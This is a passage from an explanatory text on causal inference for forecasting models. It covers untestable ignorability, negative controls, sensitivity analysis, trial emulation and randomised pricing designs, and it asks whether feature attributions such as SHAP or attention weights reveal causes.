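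Hess and colleagues added a hidden confounder to the tumour simulation and concluded that IGC-Net remained fairly robust, as its error rose only from 3.41 to 3.61. But the confounder was weak, since a one-standard-deviation increase in it raised a 50% chance of treatment only to 55%, and the forecast covered just two steps. G-Net's error did not change either, so the test provides little evidence of how robust IGC-Net would be when doctors act on a strong but unrecorded impression that a patient is getting worse.

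Tests on real outcomes have a different flaw. They favour the one-pass quantity because they compare each forecast with patients' outcomes under the treatment they received. In the HIV trial, patients treated in both months averaged 54.7, so the correct causal answer of 60 would be scored as a forecasting error. In a test predicting real blood pressure six steps ahead from 3,000 patients, the Causal Transformer had an error of 10.54 and IGC-Net 10.62. Hess and colleagues, who ran the test, rightly present it only as a sanity check.

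Scores for the same model also differ between papers. For predictions two steps ahead with γ = 10, the Causal Transformer's error was 6.72 in Huang and colleagues' tests and 3.44 in Hess and colleagues' tests. Differences in tuning or in the simulated patients could explain this, but a gap that large makes a 10% improvement in either paper hard to interpret.

### The effect and the weights inside the network

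If the three assumptions hold and the network has learned well, DeepBlip's coefficient of 20 is the effect of the second week's discount. Each coefficient measures how much the treatment at one moment changes the outcome, which is the closest these models come to a causal version of temporal attribution. This causal reading is justified by the assumptions and the way the method constructs the coefficients.

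Attention weights and selection weights inside the same network have no such justification. In the shop, DeepBlip's first network would rely heavily on first-week sales, because they predict both the second week's sales and the discount. A high attention weight on the first week would correctly reflect that reliance. But if the manager bought 60 packets from the shop's shelves in the first week, recorded sales would rise without increasing customers' demand in the second week. Giving the Temporal Fusion Transformer a causal training method would therefore change what its forecasts mean, but its selection weights would still indicate only which inputs the network uses.

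Importance scores for a causal model can also measure different things. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes importance for treatment assignment, for the outcome, for variation in the treatment effect, and for confounding. The table applies these distinctions to four variables the shop might record, assuming that the discount works better on students and that a supplier's offer affects sales only through the discount.

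| Variable | Predicts sales | Predicts the discount | Changes the discount's effect | Creates confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-week sales | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Payday | yes | no | no | no |
| Supplier's offer | no | yes | no | no |
| Share of students | yes | no | yes | no |

An analyst who applied SHAP to the estimated effect would find that first-week sales have no importance, because the discount adds 20 packets at either level of demand. Dropping them from the model for that reason would change the estimate from +20 to −28. The share of students would get a high score, but that score is associational. Students may be common in branches close to a competitor, and the competitor may be making customers respond to discounts.

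ConfoundingSHAP scores the last column, each variable's contribution to confounding. For any subset of the variables, it compares the outcomes of treated and untreated cases with the same values for those variables, then subtracts the average effect estimated after adjusting for all recorded variables. The difference is the confounding that remains after adjusting for the subset. Shapley values then divide the total confounding among the variables. In the shop example, the raw comparison gives −28 and the adjusted one gives +20, so the total confounding is −48, all of it attributed to first-week sales.

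Brockschmidt and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 17 variables, five of them confounders, and those five ranked highest in repeated runs. In a trial of HIV drugs that assigned treatment at random, the scores were close to zero. In a study of heart catheterisation in intensive care, a measure of illness severity ranked among the main confounders, and the patient's identification number, which they had added as a check, scored close to zero.

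ConfoundingSHAP covers one yes-or-no treatment at one time, so it does not yet apply to the treatment plans that IGC-Net and DeepBlip evaluate. It also assumes that the fully adjusted estimate is correct. If the shop had never recorded first-week sales, the fully adjusted estimate would itself be −28, and ConfoundingSHAP would show no confounding.

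## What data can and cannot check

Neither ConfoundingSHAP nor any other calculation that uses only the records can detect a confounder that nobody recorded. Of the three causal assumptions, analysts can partly check positivity, and they can check consistency where the records distinguish versions of a treatment. They cannot detect a failure of sequential ignorability from the records unless they know something else about the system.

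### Why accuracy cannot confirm ignorability

Gill and Robins (2001), in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data*, proved that consistency and sequential ignorability place no restriction on the distribution of the observed data. For any set of records, they construct an imaginary world in which both assumptions hold and which would produce the same records:

1. Draw a patient's first test result from its recorded distribution.
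2. For every treatment the patient could receive, draw the next result from the recorded distribution for that history and treatment. Continue until every possible series of treatments has its own results and final outcome.
3. Only now choose the actual treatments, one step at a time, by a lottery. Its odds are the recorded treatment frequencies for patients with the same history.
4. Keep the results that belong to the chosen treatments as the patient's record.

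Consistency holds because the recorded outcome is one of those drawn in step 2. Ignorability holds because the lottery depends only on the record. The new records have the original distribution because each draw comes from that distribution. Applying the construction to the stadium shop produces the gift shop, which has identical records but an effect of the opposite sign.

A forecaster's error, calibration and fit to new weeks depend only on the distribution of the records, so they are the same in two worlds that produce the same distribution but differ in what causes what. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls ignorability "fundamentally untestable".

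Further assumptions may be testable. An analyst might assume, for example, that a discount adds the same number of packets every week. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (2015) explains that a large enough sample can check such a model if the analyst assumes ignorability.

*Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) proposes a test of conditions that imply sequential ignorability. This does not contradict Gill and Robins, because the test requires extra variables that influence the treatment, and assumptions about how those variables relate to the others. In the shop example, a supplier's offer might be such a variable. If the offer still predicts sales once the price and the other records are known, then either the offer affects sales directly or something hidden affects both price and sales.

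### Counting cases and naming treatments

Positivity concerns only recorded variables, so an analyst can look for histories in which nobody received the planned treatment. But a finite sample cannot show whether patients with such a history are never treated or only rarely treated. If all 50 patients with a certain history went untreated, the probability of treatment could be zero or almost 6%.

The number of possible histories is a bigger obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce more than a million combinations, so even two million readings would provide only about two examples of each on average. Analysts therefore estimate treatment probabilities with a model, and the check is reliable only if that model is accurate. Recording more variables often makes ignorability more plausible but leaves fewer comparable cases.

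A positivity violation limits which questions the data can answer. *Causal Identification for Complex Functional Longitudinal Studies* (2022) treats positivity as a property of the intervention, not of the data. For example, if doctors always treat patients with a low CD4 count, the records may still show the effect of a different dose.

Consistency depends on how the user specifies the intervention. If a smartwatch records the type of activity, an analyst can compare hours when running raised the heart rate to 107 beats a minute with similar hours when coffee did. A clear difference in later glucose, after adjustment for the rest of the record, would suggest that "a heart rate of 107" is not a single treatment. Without activity labels, the analyst cannot detect this problem from the data. Past data also cannot show whether next month's discount will come with the same posters and shelf space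 as earlier ones.

### Negative controls

Tests that can refute ignorability rely on knowledge from outside the data. One kind uses a negative control, a variable for which the true effect is known to be zero. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) in *Negative controls and how to use them*, the treatment must not affect a negative control outcome, but the hidden factors that bias the main estimate must also affect it. The analyst repeats the analysis with the control in place of the real outcome, and any estimated effect is a sign of bias.

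The price of crackers at the stadium shop does not affect how many scarves it sells, but the size of the crowd does. If scarf sales equal hidden demand plus noise, regressing them on the cracker price gives a slope of 0.5 instead of zero, which shows that there is confounding. Light bulb sales would be a poor control because crowds don't buy light bulbs, so those sales would be unrelated to the cracker price however biased the cracker estimate was.

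The treatment can have a control too. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* gives the example of fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics that may cause seizures. Doctors prescribe both fluoroquinolones and macrolides, another class of antibiotics, for respiratory infections, but macrolides do not raise the risk of seizures. If seizures also appear to increase after macrolides, the infections are probably responsible for part of the association between fluoroquinolones and seizures.

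Bots and colleagues list three reasons why a biased study may still pass a negative-control test. The control analysis may have too little data, two biases may cancel, or the control may not share the important confounder. They also cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the bias.

How researchers define a pass also matters. *Estimation of influenza vaccine effectiveness in elderly people*, a Finnish study, used hospital admissions outside the flu season as its control. The researchers considered residual confounding unlikely if the 95% interval for the adjusted hazard ratio included 1. An interval from 0.75 to 1.05 would pass, even though it is compatible with a spurious 25% reduction in risk.

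### Effects that come too early

An apparent effect is suspicious if it occurs before the treatment could have worked. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which older people vaccinated against flu had fewer hospital admissions during the flu season. The association was virtually the same before the season began, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a similar check in a study of COVID-19 vaccines in US veterans, which looked at infections in the first ten days after vaccination, before the vaccines could have had an effect.

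As a check, a retailer could estimate the "effect" of a promotion on sales in the week before it started. This check would miss a hidden cause that starts at the same time as the promotion, such as a festival. It could also raise a false alarm if customers knew about the promotion in advance and postponed their purchases, because the fall in sales would be a real effect of the promotion.

The test is also hard to apply when treatment responds to the past. If a manager discounts crackers after a poor first week, sales will always be low before a discount, even if the records contain every reason for the discount. The analyst would have to test something that the manager did not react to.

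### Disagreement between sites or periods

If a price change has the same effect in every branch of a chain, estimates that differ by more than chance would show that at least one is wrong. But equally biased branches would agree. Suppose hidden demand Z and the number of tourists W both influence the price X and sales Y:

X = αW + Z + u

Y = −X + 2W + 3Z + e

W, Z, u and e are independent with variance 1, and α varies between branches. A regression of sales on price and tourists gives

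Y = 0.5X + (2 − 1.5α)W

on average. Every branch therefore shows the same wrong price effect, +0.5 instead of −1, and so would every year of records from one branch. The apparent effect of tourists does vary, falling from 2 where α = 0 to 0.5 where α = 1 and −1 where α = 2.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, fit a model of treatment and a model of the outcome at each site, then test whether the two models' coefficients are related across sites. The test needs no randomised data and allows the treatment effect to differ between sites.

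Karlsson and Krijthe's test assumes that treatment policies vary independently of how the outcome responds, which is doubtful in retail. A manager whose tourists buy more has a good reason to charge them more, so the coefficients for price and sales could be related even without a hidden confounder. Karlsson and Krijthe acknowledge that a rejection does not show which assumption failed.

### What a randomised trial can refute

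A randomised trial gives an independent estimate of the average effect among its participants. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan et al., 2025) proves that, when effects vary between people, trial data can show that an observational estimate is wrong, but cannot show that it is right for everyone without further assumptions. Similarly, a trial can put a lower limit on hidden confounding but no useful upper limit.

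The proof uses errors confined to very rare types of patient. If an estimate is badly wrong only for one patient in a million, a trial of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of including such a patient, so no test could reliably distinguish that estimate from one with no error. Fawkes and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the error changes smoothly between similar patients, which lets them build intervals for the true effect.

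Even a large error can go undetected in a small trial. For the test in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025), the chance of detecting a confounder rises with the sample size and the strength of the link between the confounder and treatment.

### Two large comparisons, and newer ones

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.3 million users. Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see the advertisement, or a control group, who could not. To imitate an ordinary campaign, the researchers ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw the advertisement with those who did not.

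They adjusted this comparison with more than 5,000 user features in two ways. Stratified matching compares users with similar estimated probabilities of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning first subtracts predicted exposure and outcome from their observed values, as DeepBlip does. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisement increased each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratified matching |
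|---|---|---|---|
| early, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| late, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the median lift for late outcomes almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues attribute this error more to the data than to the models. Facebook decides who sees an advertisement partly by predicting how each user will respond, and platforms do not usually keep the auction-level records that would show the full basis for that decision.

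Results for medicines are better. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023), a report on the RCT-DUPLICATE project, compared 32 drug trials with studies of US insurance claims. The team copied each trial's design as closely as the claims allowed, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered the protocol before analysing outcomes. The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82, and 66% of the database estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% interval.

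Adjustment made a large difference in some cases. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87, meaning the outcome occurred at a 13% lower rate with the drug. Matching moved the database estimate from 0.57 to 0.82, closer to the trial result. But for IMPACT, a trial in lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85 in the trial and 1.13 in the matched database study, so the two disagreed about whether the drug helped. The team also estimated hazard ratios for two trials before their results were public, getting 0.91 and 1.35. The trial results were later reported as 0.98 and 1.28.

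The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the database studies could emulate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers divided the trials this way after the fact, and they had chosen trials that seemed suitable for emulation.

In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reviewed a broader set of 106 pairs, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among 62 closer emulations. The average error was close to zero, but emulations gave lower ratios than the trials on average for blood clots and higher ratios for respiratory outcomes.

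Results are also mixed in cancer studies. In *Target trial emulation in oncology*, nine of 21 emulations agreed with their trials on both statistical significance and effect size. Those nine reproduced a median of 80% of the trial's eligibility criteria, compared with 52% for the rest.

A comparison can fail for reasons other than hidden confounding. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* studies how differences in design account for the gaps in RCT-DUPLICATE. For example, patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug sooner than trial participants, so the two studies estimate the effects of different treatments. Agreement is also limited evidence about a new question. A database that gives the right answer for one diabetes drug may lack data on the main confounder for another, and a good result for medicines is weak evidence about prices.

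### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how badly ignorability would have to fail to overturn a conclusion. Karlsson and Krijthe point out that researchers can always do this analysis, but they need suitable data to run tests that could refute ignorability.

In an early example from 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered the claim that smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers only because of some hidden trait. For this to be true, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

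The same reasoning applies to SSM-CGM's estimate that a raised heart rate changes glucose by −5.0 mg/dL. Suppose that, among people with the same recorded history, a hidden factor U averages 0.5 units higher under the raised heart-rate plan than under the ordinary plan. If each unit of U changes glucose by γ under both plans, U alone produces a difference of 0.5γ. To account for the whole estimate, γ would have to be −10 mg/dL per unit.

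Cycling is a candidate for U, because it raises the heart rate while adding few steps to the watch's count. U is 1 for people who cycle during the hour and 0 for everyone else. A difference of 0.5 means the share of cyclists is 50 percentage points higher under the raised heart-rate plan. Cycling would then have to lower glucose by 10 mg/dL, about the change that Isaac and Patel's later model forecast for running. If the shares differed by only 10 points, cycling would have to lower glucose by 50 mg/dL, which is much less plausible.

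Brockschmidt and colleagues' scores for recorded confounders are a useful benchmark for hidden ones. If a hidden factor would have to be several times as strong as the strongest recorded one to overturn the estimate, the estimate is fairly safe.

An estimate's sensitivity to hidden confounding can change even if the effect does not. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) compares US survey data from 1971–74 and 2015–16, and concludes that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer have become more sensitive. It measures sensitivity by how closely poverty predicts smoking, relative to the variation in smoking that the recorded variables leave unexplained.

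Estimates of effects over time are even more sensitive to hidden factors. If hidden factors could change the odds of treatment by a factor of up to 1.5 at each step, an inverse-probability weight could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 after one step and about 130 after twelve, so the bounds on the effect of a long plan are very wide. With no limit on hidden factors, the bounds depend on the possible range of the outcome. For example, if 10% of people followed a plan and their glucose averaged 140 mg/dL, and glucose can lie between 40 and 400, the average if everyone followed the plan could be anywhere from 50 to 374.

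### Experiments on prices and timing

A retailer can make ignorability true by design, as a sequentially randomised trial does. If software sets the prices and the retailer logs every input, the record contains everything that determined each price. But software that always sets the same price for the same inputs violates positivity. Randomising the price solves this, for instance by charging either 2.00 or 2.50 in each shop and week.

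The amount of data needed depends on how much sales fluctuate. Suppose a discount adds 20 packets to weekly sales, which otherwise have a standard deviation of 30. Detecting the effect with 80% probability takes about 70 independent shop-weeks, which is 16 months for one shop or seven weeks for ten.

A switching design, in which the same shop alternates between prices, helps when there is only one shop or when a discount at one branch draws customers from another. The schedule matters because customers stock up. Suppose a discount adds 20 packets in its own week and takes 8 away from the following week:

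| Schedule | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| strict alternation every week | 28 |
| random choice every week | 20 |
| long blocks, leaving out the first week of each | 12 |

When discount and full-price weeks strictly alternate, every full-price week follows a discount and so sells 8 fewer packets, which exaggerates the gain from discounting. The random schedule shows the immediate effect of one discount, and long blocks show the effect of discounting continuously. To check a what-if forecast, an analyst has to simulate the schedule the experiment used.

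Randomised timing suits a change that every branch will eventually receive. The retailer picks each branch's starting week at random and compares the branches that have started with those still waiting. Sales before the change provide a check, because they should not differ on average between early and late starters unless customers anticipate the change. The design cannot show the long-run effect, because eventually no branch is left waiting.

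The experimental weeks can also test the forecasting model. For each week, the analyst records the model's forecasts at both prices before revealing the lottery's result, then compares the average predicted difference with the measured difference. Bai could do this for the wind tunnel and the light tunnel because their controls varied at random.

### Are high-ranked variables usually causes?

Many researchers who accept that attributions are not causal still recommend them for generating hypotheses, as Isaac and colleagues do. They assume that a high-ranked variable is more likely to be a cause than one chosen by a simpler method. Isaac and colleagues did not test this assumption, and neither did Zhao and Hastie, who recommend partial dependence plots for the same purpose. Neither team went on to change the variables that the model relied on most.

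Simulations provide some evidence. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compare SHAP scores with true intervention effects in five small causal systems:

| Variable | High SHAP importance | Changing it affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| direct cause | yes | yes |
| mediator | yes | yes |
| cause that acts only through the mediator | no | yes |
| effect of the outcome | yes | no |
| collider, an effect of both a cause and the outcome | yes | no |
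| variable linked to the outcome by a recorded common cause | no | no |

Two of the four variables with high importance are causes. An experimenter who tested only these four would miss the cause that acts through the mediator. The researchers chose these systems to show how the two measures can disagree, so the proportions do not indicate how often the measures disagree in real data.

A broader test in the same paper used randomly generated systems from eleven families. The correlation between a variable's simple association with the outcome and its true effect ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. Associations were therefore informative about effects in these simulations, but the test did not show that SHAP scores are more informative than plain correlations.

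FADO, a network trained on simulated systems to predict intervention effects, achieved correlations between 0.74 and 0.99 on new systems from the same families. But when several systems fit the records equally well, its prediction tends towards an average of their effects, weighted by how common each system was in training. If the stadium shop and the gift shop had been equally common in training, it would predict −0.25 for both, although the true effects are −1 and +0.5.

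Causal claims based on model attributions are easier to test in cell biology, where experiments can switch off thousands of genes one at a time. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) finds that attention weights mainly reflect which genes are active together, not unique information about which genes regulate others.

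A fair test of a forecasting model's variable ranking would start with the variables that someone can change. Researchers would take the highest-ranked of these, an equal number chosen at random, and an equal number chosen by experienced staff or by simple correlation. They would then randomise each variable and count how many in each group affect the outcome. They should fix the lists and the size of a meaningful effect in advance, and test some low-ranked variables to find causes the ranking misses.

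Such a test would need many variables. If 8 of 20 high-ranked variables had an effect, compared with 3 of 20 chosen at random, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With 60 variables in each group and the same proportions (24 and 9), chance would be very unlikely to produce such a gap.
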